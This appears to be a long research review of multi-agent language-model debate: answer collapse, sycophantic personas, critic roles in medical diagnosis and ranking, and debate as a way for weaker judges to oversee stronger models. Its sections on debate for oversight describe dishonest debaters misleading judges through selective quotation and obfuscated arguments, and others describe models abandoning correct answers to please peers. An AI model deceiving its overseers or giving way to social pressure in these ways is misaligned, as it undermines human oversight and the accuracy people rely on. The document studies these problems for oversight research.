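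Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why a better rule is hard to find. A change of answer is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. A rule that blocks only harmful changes must therefore identify which original answers were right, and a system that could do that would hardly need the debate. Hu tested how well signals such as a model's stated confidence and its internal activations predict whether its first answer was right. The measure was the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model and question set. One confidence rule blocked about 95% of the harmful changes, but it also blocked most of the useful ones.

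Hu's experiment gave the models the number of peers who had chosen another answer but not their reasons, so the results measure the effects of social pressure more than those of argument. Hu's limit applies only to signals from the model itself. A log showing that engineers had reversed the database change would be new information, and Hu recommends adding such information before members revise their answers.

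### Testing for collapse risk before a debate

Before running any debates, Li and colleagues also use an eight-probe test to look for models that are likely to collapse. They ask a model a question, record its answer and then challenge it in eight ways. The challenges come in four strengths, from a hesitant suggestion of another answer to a flat assertion that the model is wrong. They use each strength once on its own and once with a claim that other experts in the discussion agree. If the model's first answer was right, every challenge pushes it toward a wrong one.

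The flip rate is the share of the eight challenges after which the model changes its answer. Two differences separate the possible causes:

- social effect = flip rate with the claim of agreement − flip rate without it
- argument effect = flip rate for the two stronger challenges − flip rate for the two weaker ones

On 188 shared questions, the claim of agreement raised Qwen3-4B's flip rate by 18 points, and stronger challenges raised it by 39. GLM-4.6's flip rate rose by 2 and 45 points, so it responded almost entirely to the strength of the challenge. In the version for models that Li and colleagues ran on their own machines, the strongest challenge is hardly an argument, because it is a claim that the model's reasoning contains a fundamental error, with no error identified. A model that gives way to it may be responding to a confident tone.

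Li and colleagues compared the flip rate with the collapse rate, the share of initially correct majorities that end up wrong. Because related models aren't independent evidence, they averaged the 14 models' results within seven families, such as Qwen and OpenAI, then ranked the families on both measures. The rankings match for the four families that collapse least. Among the other three, Meta has the highest flip rate but the third-highest collapse rate, behind Qwen and Phi. The rank correlation is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

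Accuracy before debate predicts collapse nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.82. Weaker models flip and collapse more often, so the test may mostly measure ability. After adjusting for initial accuracy, Li and colleagues still find a correlation of 0.77, but with only seven families, chance alone would produce one that strong about 9% of the time. The first vote already provides initial accuracy, whereas the full test takes 14,400 challenges for 200 questions, several times the roughly 3,000 responses needed to run the debates. A lighter version of the test takes 1,600 challenges.

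The social effect on its own had almost no correlation with the collapse rate. In these panels, a general tendency to change answers predicted collapse better than a specific tendency to follow the majority. Once the first answers are in, disagreement among the copies predicts which debates will collapse better than the flip rate does. Neither gives a good rule for stopping debates, because disagreement also precedes corrections. Li and colleagues fitted a rule based on the flip rate to three of the open models at a time and tested it on the fourth, and each time the best setting was never to stop a debate.

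### Agreeable and resistant personas

Two earlier metrics concentrate on what goes wrong. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy, in panels of two or three members. They sort the state of a panel after each round into four kinds:

- positive agreement (PA): all members give the right answer
- negative agreement (NA): all members give the same wrong answer
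- positive disagreement (PD): the members disagree and at least one is right
- negative disagreement (ND): the members disagree and all are wrong

The Disagreement Collapse Rate takes the debates that start in positive disagreement and measures how many fail to end in positive agreement. The Negative Agreement Rate looks at one round at a time and measures how often a panel in positive disagreement has no right member left after the next round. With bars for the number of debates in a set,

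DCR = |PD_0 ∩ (NA_final ∪ ND_final ∪ PD_final)| / |PD_0|

NAR = |PD_r ∩ (NA_(r+1) ∪ ND_(r+1))| / |PD_r|

Yao and colleagues describe the Negative Agreement Rate as how often one member abandons a right answer, but their formula refers to the state of the whole panel.

Panels whose members never changed their answers would score very differently on the two metrics. Their Negative Agreement Rate would be a perfect 0%, because no right answer would disappear, even though they would never correct a wrong one. Their Disagreement Collapse Rate would be 100%, because no disagreement would end. That 100% would include panels with two right members and one wrong one, even though their majority vote is right. Neither metric counts a panel that starts out unanimous and then moves from a wrong answer to the right one, or the reverse.

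Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when the Disagreement Collapse Rate is high. Two copies of Qwen3-32B failed to reach the right consensus in 62.7% of the MMLU-Pro debates that began in positive disagreement. Yet the pair's overall accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for one copy alone. With three copies, the rate fell to 31.7% and accuracy rose to 72.1%.

Yao and colleagues then used prompts to set how agreeable each member was, on a scale from 1 to 8. The prompt for a "troublemaker," at level 1, puts accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. The prompt for a "peacemaker," at level 8, includes the line "Your primary goal is to please other agents." They tried every combination of levels for pairs of models on commonsense questions. Two copies of Qwen scored lowest when both were peacemakers, at 82.0%. Their best combination scored 83.9%, barely above the 83.6% they scored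 without personas. A Qwen paired with a Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, with the highest score when both were troublemakers.

However, the best combinations across the experiments often mixed peacemakers with troublemakers, and the best panel of three on the commonsense questions had one peacemaker. This fits the idea that a panel needs some members who will give up a wrong answer. But Yao and colleagues used the same questions to score dozens of combinations and to pick the best, so the small gains may partly be luck. Even the best pair of Qwens scored below the 85.5% that a single copy got alone.

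## A planner with a critic: medical diagnosis and smaller systems

In most of the debates above, every member had the same job. A system can also pair a planner with a critic, who doesn't need a better answer to be useful, as long as it finds faults that the planner can repair. A prominent example in medicine is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO).

### Five physicians played by one model

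Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, have a single model play five physicians:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each, and updates it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger is the devil's advocate. It looks for signs that the panel is clinging to its first idea, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
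- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After each discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. An objection can therefore lead to a test that settles it, which was impossible in the exam-question debates.

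One published transcript covers a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. Nori and colleagues ran the case on the day it appeared in a medical journal, so it can't have been in the model's training data. After three rounds of questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in tissue, ranked second, and lymphoma third.

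The panel proposed a blood test for IgG4, and Dr. Test-Chooser added some cheap general blood tests. Dr. Challenger said that bone involvement could shift the diagnosis to Erdheim-Chester, but agreed that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approved the order. The IgG4 level came back normal, so Erdheim-Chester moved to the top of the list. In the next turn, Dr. Test-Chooser ordered X-rays of the leg bones, a tissue sample and a gene test. All three pointed to Erdheim-Chester, the correct diagnosis.

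The challenger had little effect on the outcome of the first of these turns. It named a diagnosis that was already on the list and didn't oppose the test, and the panel changed its ranking because of the blood result. Its remark about bones may have prompted the X-rays one turn later, but Dr. Test-Chooser might have ordered them anyway. Rerunning the turn several times without the remark would help settle this.

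In the transcript, the physicians' remarks also appear as one message. If the model wrote them all at once, the challenger lacked a separate context, one of the conditions that Chang and Chang set for a critic.

### Accuracy and cost per case

Nori and colleagues tested the panel on 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects difficult, instructive cases. Each test begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel requests it. If the file lacks a requested result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the panel was on the wrong track.

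The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so its responses could reveal it. In the woman's case, it invented the normal IgG4 level and two of the three results that pointed to Erdheim-Chester (the tissue findings and the X-rays). The third, the gene result, came from the file. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

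Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of four or more counts as correct. A case costs $300 per visit plus the price of the tests at a large US health system. All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table use OpenAI's o3.

| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 most recent cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
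| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), describes the top accuracy as more than four times that of experienced physicians. The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years of experience, but they were all generalists, and many of these cases would normally go to a specialist. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and worked without search engines, language models or other online sources, because the answers are online. Their 19.9% accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how physicians do in practice, and the comparison does not measure the value of a critic.

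The comparison with o3 alone is more relevant. The panel without a budget solved about ten more of the 304 cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 40% drop in average cost was significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the same set of roles, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

The ensemble's gain over o3 alone was significant, but the ensemble combines several independent panels and uses another panel to choose the best diagnosis. The experiments on voting showed that combining several answers often helps even without debate. Nori and colleagues don't report an ensemble of plain o3 runs, so the last few points of the gain may not come from the roles.

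### No test without the challenger

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure its contribution. Nori and colleagues report no ablation that removes the challenger. Their only ablation compares ordering tests in batches with ordering them one at a time, and accuracy was 83.9% with both methods on the 56 most recent cases.

The panel and the lone model also differed in several ways besides the challenger. The lone model received a short prompt to order tests, ask questions and give a diagnosis. Unlike the panel, it was not told to rank several diagnoses or consider prices, and it was not limited to three tests per round. Any of these differences could explain the savings.

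Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and the lone model disagreed. They report that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis, and they credit both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger for this. Their main example is a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin in the first round, so even this example doesn't show the challenger correcting a mistake.

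The results therefore support using the whole set of roles to cut costs and to make weaker models more accurate. They can't show whether the challenger prevented errors, caused some, or had no effect. They also can't show whether a single physician role told to "list what would prove you wrong" would do just as well.

Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. As ummid.com reports in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system now runs on GPT-5 and solved 83.2% of the journal cases. On 325 cases from a hospital emergency department, it solved 80.3%, compared with 46.8% for physicians. Physicians in the new study could use reference materials, which raised their accuracy on the journal cases from about 22% to 36%, so the system was a little over twice as accurate as they were instead of nearly four times. The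 tests the system chose cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

The panel still includes a member that critically reviews results, according to Cuarto Poder's *Desarrollan IA para diagnosticar enfermedades*. Webtekno's *Microsoft’un Yapay Zekâsı, Doktorları Geride Bıraktı!* reports that the panel continued to outperform models working alone as the underlying models improved, though the study did not include the newest models. None of these accounts includes a result for the panel without its critic.

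Other diagnostic systems do have ablations of this kind, with mixed results. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses problems by asking questions. On 100 cases, it scored 79.2 with a step that criticizes its hypotheses and 74.0 without it. If the system had always chosen the best diagnosis it considered, it would have scored 89.2 with the step and 85.5 without it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from adding better diagnoses to the list, rather than from choosing better among those already there.

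*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) reports that a system for diagnosing heart disease got four fewer cases right out of 1,000 when it included a debate between an "angel" and a "devil" (86.3% accuracy, down from 86.7%). The system's written output became more similar to the reference text, with one similarity score rising from 44.5 to 47.5. A reader could easily take the fuller text as a sign of a better diagnosis.

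### An evaluator that made rankings worse

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025), in *The Future is Agentic*, separate the effects of different roles more clearly, using a much simpler decision. A model receives a list of a customer's Amazon purchases and ten products, one of which the customer bought next. It ranks the ten by how likely the customer is to buy them.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo tested each of seven arrangements, all using GPT-5-mini, on 400 randomly chosen customers and 400 with unusually varied purchases. In the evaluator arrangement, one call ranks the products, a second criticizes the ranking and a third revises it. In the debate, two rankers exchange rankings and revise them. In another, a planner outlines a strategy, three rankers apply it separately and an arbitrator combines their rankings.

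The score depends on where the right product appears in the ranking:

score = 1 / log₂(position + 1)

First place earns 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. The table shows the average score for four of the arrangements and the cost of 1,000 rankings for the random customers.

| Arrangement | Random customers | Varied purchases | Cost per 1,000 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranker | 0.720 | 0.632 | $2.17 |
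| Ranker and evaluator | 0.692 | 0.625 | $8.31 |
| Debate between two rankers | 0.721 | 0.635 | $9.33 |
| Planner, three rankers, arbitrator | 0.716 | 0.647 | $11.21 |

The evaluator arrangement scored lowest of the seven in both groups and cost almost four times as much as a single ranker. Debate made almost no difference. For customers with varied purchases, the best result came from combining three separate rankings, which resembles a vote more than a critique. The scores have no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, including the evaluator's loss of 0.007 in the second group.

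Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo explain the evaluator's effect as error propagation. If message i in a pipeline is wrong with probability p_i, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one message is wrong is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_k)

If two messages are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 19%. That chance rises with every added message, even one that corrects an earlier mistake, so the formula can't explain why a critic makes the final answer worse. It counts errors anywhere in the pipeline, but the customer sees only the final ranking.

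Their more useful observation is that the evaluator had nothing to check the ranking against. It received the same purchase data as the ranker, and the ranking didn't show which product the customer went on to buy. When the ranker had already put the right product first, the critique could only leave it there or lead the ranker to move it down.

### A critic with the power to overrule

A critic's influence also depends on what happens to its objections. In *LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the critic can replace the planner's decision. The task is a text game in which a model explores a cave to find gold. A breeze means that an adjacent room has a pit, and a stench means that one has a monster. The model has to work out from these signs which rooms are safe.

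At every step, the planner proposes a move. The critic is the same model with a different prompt. It receives the same observations, gives the move a confidence score between 0 and 1, and may suggest an alternative. The program carries out the planner's move if the score is above 0.7 and the critic's alternative if it is below. A higher threshold would make the critic overrule the planner more often, but Huanyu Li and colleagues report results only for 0.7.

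Suppose the planner proposes to enter a room next to one with a breeze. Evidence from another explored room might already prove that the proposed room contains the pit. The critic can deduce this and give the move a score of 0.2. But nobody checks the alternative the critic suggests, so a mistaken critic can replace a safe move with one that leads into the pit.

GPT-4o-mini found the gold in 66 of 150 games (44.0%) without the critic and 76 of 150 (50.7%) with it. If the games are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The critic nearly doubled the tokens used per game, from 3,258 to 6,256, and more than doubled the time per step.

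The comparison may also change two things at once. As Huanyu Li and colleagues describe it, the planner with a critic writes down its guesses about the pits and the monster and carries them to the next step, while the planner without a critic doesn't. In a separate experiment without a critic, carrying guesses forward raised the success rate of another model, o1-mini, from 65.3% to 78.7%. They report that GPT-4o-mini benefited less from carrying guesses forward, but part of its gain with the critic could still come from the notes.

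Using a stronger model may work better than adding a critic. Even without carrying guesses forward, o1-mini succeeded more often than GPT-4o-mini with a critic and used fewer tokens by the published count, although each step took about three times as long. Huanyu Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini with two independent attempts at each move, so the critic's benefit may come from a second try rather than from criticism.

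### Does the critic's confidence reveal a good objection?

Since some critics raise false alarms, a company might want to act only on objections the critic made with confidence. It could measure confidence by the score a model states, as in the cave game, or by the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied the second measure in *The Confident Liar*.

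Their system has three roles. The Constructor argues for an answer, the Auditor looks for errors and gaps in that argument, and the Synthesizer reads both and makes the decision. In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini debated how to grade student essays. They prompted the Constructor to present only an essay's strengths and the Auditor to present only its weaknesses.

For each response, Keramati and colleagues recorded the logarithm of the probability of every token. For a two-token response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average of the logarithms would be about −0.40. Values closer to zero mean that the model gave its own wording a higher probability. They then had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning from 1 to 3 on each of three criteria: following instructions, justifying claims and citing evidence. GPT-5-mini also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence.

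Confidence correlated more strongly with the grades for the Constructor (0.335 on average) than for the Auditor (0.177), where 0 means no relationship. It also detected critical failures better for the Constructor, scoring 0.804 compared with 0.634 for the Auditor, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All these figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many measures of confidence, such as averages over the start or end of a response, and report the strongest result for each criterion.

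So an Auditor's confidence is weak evidence that its objection is well argued, and even weaker evidence that the objection is right. GPT-5-mini was instructed to grade the reasoning without judging whether the position was correct, so a well-organized attack on an excellent essay could earn full marks. Keramati and colleagues plan to compare both confidence and grades with the correctness of the final decision, in math and factual questions as well as essays, but don't report those results.

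The Auditor's prompt may explain part of the difference. The Auditor had to write about weaknesses even when an essay was strong, which may require less predictable wording no matter how well it follows its instructions. Keramati and colleagues suggest instead that a critic has more possible arguments to choose from.

### When a critic is worth its cost

The earlier formula for collapses and corrections also applies to a critic if the planner changes its plan only after an objection. A correction then requires the critic to object to a wrong plan and the planner to repair it. A collapse requires the critic to object to a right plan and the planner to spoil it. If p is the share of plans that start right, then

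change in accuracy = (1 − p)hr − pfd

where

- h is the share of wrong plans that the critic objects to
- r is the share of those that the planner then repairs
- f is the share of right plans that the critic objects to
- d is the share of those that the planner then spoils

Suppose a critic objects to 60% of wrong plans and 30% of right ones. After an objection, the planner repairs half of the wrong plans and spoils a quarter of the right ones. If 50% of plans start right, the critic raises accuracy by about 11 percentage points. If 80% start right, it adds nothing, because the planner spoils as many plans as it repairs. With an even better planner, the critic lowers accuracy. This could be one reason MAI-DxO's roles raised the accuracy of weaker models more than that of o3, though the experiment doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

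One way to improve a critic is to give it information the planner lacks. *AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that plans how to adapt a language model to a specialized field. Some agents propose methods based on published research and past practice. One critic checks the proposal against the user's requirements, such as the computing budget, and another checks it against statistics from the user's data. If the plan needs more computing time than the user has, the objection rests on a number anyone can verify. Sinha and colleagues report that the whole system beats earlier tools, but that result alone doesn't show how much the critics contributed.

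A critic with the same information as the planner can also help if faults are easier to find than to avoid. Designing a database change that engineers can reverse takes skill, but testing whether a proposed change is reversible may take one attempt on a copy of the database. A critic that runs this test will catch most irreversible changes and rarely object to a sound one. It would not have this advantage over the planner if it only reread the release notes.

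*ProofLoom* (2026) describes a similar system for mathematics, which translates research mathematics into a form that a computer can check and repairs the translation when problems arise. One component, the Judge, checks whether a proposed repair is mathematically valid. On 43 difficult cases, human reviewers found one wrong repair with the Judge and six without it. Without the Judge, the number of cases with a correct diagnosis and a sound direction for the repair also fell, from 33 to 29. The Judge probably helps because checking that a repair preserves a theorem's meaning is easier than inventing the repair, but this small experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

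Whether the extra computing matters depends on how much a mistake costs. Nori and colleagues put the models' running cost at about 15 cents per case, while the medical tests cost thousands of dollars. Even a critic that tripled the computing bill would pay for itself if it prevented one unnecessary brain scan in hundreds of cases. For product rankings, model calls are the main expense, and the evaluator added to it while making the rankings worse.

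## An adjudicator hearing two advocates

A critic gives its objections to a planner, who can act on or ignore them. In a debate for oversight, two models instead address an adjudicator, usually called the judge, who knows less than they do. The release manager who can't read the database code is an example of such a judge.

### Why a lie may be easier to expose than to defend

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose this kind of debate as a way to train AI systems. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm this in any particular setting.

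"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which a judge asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward it until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each model has a reason to look for the fact that would most damage the other's answer. The judge, who hadn't thought of the passport, only has to assess the facts they find rather than compare every destination.

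Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. Instead of testing a million numbers, the judge can ask Alice how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points out which half to check. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

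Irving and colleagues also prove that a judge who can run only fast procedures could settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Without a debate, the same judge can check a single model's solution to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

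Real debaters aren't perfect, and the argument depends on several conditions:

- The judge can assess the statement on which the debate ends, even if it contradicts what the judge believed before.
- The debaters are about equally skilled. Otherwise, the stronger one can tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.
- A debater can't fake the evidence it reveals. Two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.
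- The judge rules against a debater for one exposed flaw, even if its other points sound convincing.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of this setup with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the programs chose to reveal. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and neither could fake a pixel. The judge named the right digit for 59.4% of the images when it saw six random pixels, and for 88.9% when it saw the pixels from the debates. The second figure fell to 74.4% if the lying program didn't have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. A company can take the same precaution by making each advocate state the decision it will argue for before the debate begins.

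### Judges who couldn't read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They gave two debaters a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the answers but not the story. Each debater defended one answer for three rounds, using at most 150 words per round. A program marked the debaters' quotations that matched the story exactly, and the researchers instructed the judge to trust only those quotations.

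For comparison, Khan and colleagues tested a setup they call consultancy, in which a single model defended one of the answers while the judge asked it questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer as often as the right one.

| | Accuracy of a model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge who guessed would score 50%. The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, and Khan and colleagues expect that people who could read it would score at least 89%. Debate therefore seems to have made human judges nearly as accurate as judges who can read the story. How much they gained is uncertain, because the scores with and without help come from different questions.

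Khan and colleagues also made some debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and letting another model pick the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, which supports the claim that lies are hard to defend.

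The test may overstate how well debate works, though. Developers had trained these models to be honest, and the debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose plausible wrong answers and revised the prompts to reduce this problem, but a model that had learned to deceive might defend wrong answers better.

### Debate without a hidden text

A well-chosen quotation can supply a judge with missing information, but it may not be enough for a judge who lacks a skill, such as the ability to follow a proof. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

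On three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. Every judge except the weakest, Gemma7B, was more accurate with a debate than without help. All the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. So if an adjudicator can read the evidence, a company should provide it directly rather than rely on advocates to quote it.

On the other six sets, the judge had the same material as the debaters, and the benefit mostly disappeared. In the five sets without images, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate than they were alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, which had the same knowledge and skills it had. Debate beat consultancy, but that is a weak baseline because half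 the consultants argue for a wrong answer and nobody contradicts them.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so the judges seem to have gained little from watching the debaters answer each other. Khan and colleagues likewise found that extra rounds didn't help model judges and made weak ones less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also examined debates in which one side defended the answer the model would have given if asked directly. This is closer to practical use, where a company must decide whether to accept a model's proposal. When the proposal was wrong, judges noticed much more often if an opponent attacked it than if a lone consultant defended it. When the proposal was right, an opponent made judges somewhat less likely to accept it. Most proposals were right, so the judges' overall accuracy was about the same or lower with an opponent. An opponent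 may still be worthwhile for the payment app, where a bad release could do far more harm than a day's delay.

### What an assigned opponent can contribute

Irving and colleagues' design doesn't assign sides, so both models may give the same answer and neither has to lie. The later tests did assign sides, so one debater often defended an answer it wouldn't have given unprompted. Its disagreement was performative. The judge could learn nothing from the disagreement itself, because every debate had an opponent, but could still learn from what the opponent managed to find.

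Suppose the payment company assigns a model to argue against every release. In 70% of bad releases and 5% of sound ones, the model finds a fault that the release manager can check. If half of all releases are bad, finding a checkable fault raises the probability that a release is bad to 93%, and finding none lowers it to 24%. These probabilities depend on how often the search succeeds, not on whether the model would have opposed the release unprompted.

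Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by removing either the quotations or the arguments around them. The model judge did worst with arguments alone, because a debater could then invent events in the story. It did best with quotations alone, so the debaters' arguments mainly helped the side with the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments in their main tests because that format is more natural for human judges.

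The opponent also makes it harder to hide evidence. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, a consultant defending the wrong answer quoted selectively, and the judge couldn't get the key evidence from it. An opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage but may not find it. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. An assigned opponent is therefore of little use if it can't search the evidence well.

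### Judges swayed by length and confidence

A judge may also reward the wrong qualities. Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse. The judges sometimes changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and accepted quotations that the program had not verified. To limit these effects, the researchers capped the length of the arguments and had model judges assess each debate twice, with the order reversed.

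The model judges were overconfident too, whereas the human judges tended to be underconfident. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. A company could accept a human judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, though the same rule would be riskier with a model judge.

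A judge may choose the wrong answer even after a debater clearly refutes it. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve concerned logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The debater with the right answer had often correctly identified its opponent's mistake, but the judge did not use the correction. A current model would probably make fewer such errors, but current debaters also argue better, and oversight has to work even when the debaters are stronger than the judge.

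People can be vulnerable as well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed questions with AI persuaders. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their answers. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. A judge who knows less than the debaters will often be unsure, and so can't count on false claims being less persuasive than true ones.

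### Flaws that neither debater can find

The original proposal was to train models through debate, but the experiments by Khan et al. and Kenton et al. mainly prompted existing models to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters learned by competing against copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate, as the title indicates.

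Training could also teach a dishonest debater to make obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Her opponent, Bob, knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To identify a false claim he would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. He has to guess which range contains one, and will probably lose even though he is right that the number isn't prime.

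*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol in which the debater with the right answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human can judge. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

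Prover-estimator debate avoids this by giving the models different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

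A simplified example with one round shows why hiding a flaw no longer pays. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, but says that they can't all be true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

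Bob can therefore reject Alice's overall claim without locating the flaw.

The protocol is harder on some honest provers, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts have only a limited effect on its conclusion. If the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, then for some fairly small number ρ,

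Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most did, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps is more fragile, with a ρ of 10, because a single error defeats it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it can win against any estimator. Against a dishonest prover, an estimator can win on average with computation comparable to the prover's. If a true claim has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects it, which is the safer mistake when a company is deciding on an irreversible change. The method works only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with every extra part. An earlier version of the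 main theorem contained an error, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability.

The proof assumes that the human judges the last round correctly, so it offers no protection against a judge who overlooks a clear refutation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters who follow the rules may disclose sensitive information in the transcript. A debate over the database change, for example, could expose customer records.

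### An adjudicator that scores each exchange

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built an adjudicator for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. The debaters argue from different philosophical outlooks. Each writes its position as a list of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and rates the strength of each item from 0 to 1. In every round, the debaters challenge items in one another's lists. The defender can refute a challenge, concede it or defer answering.

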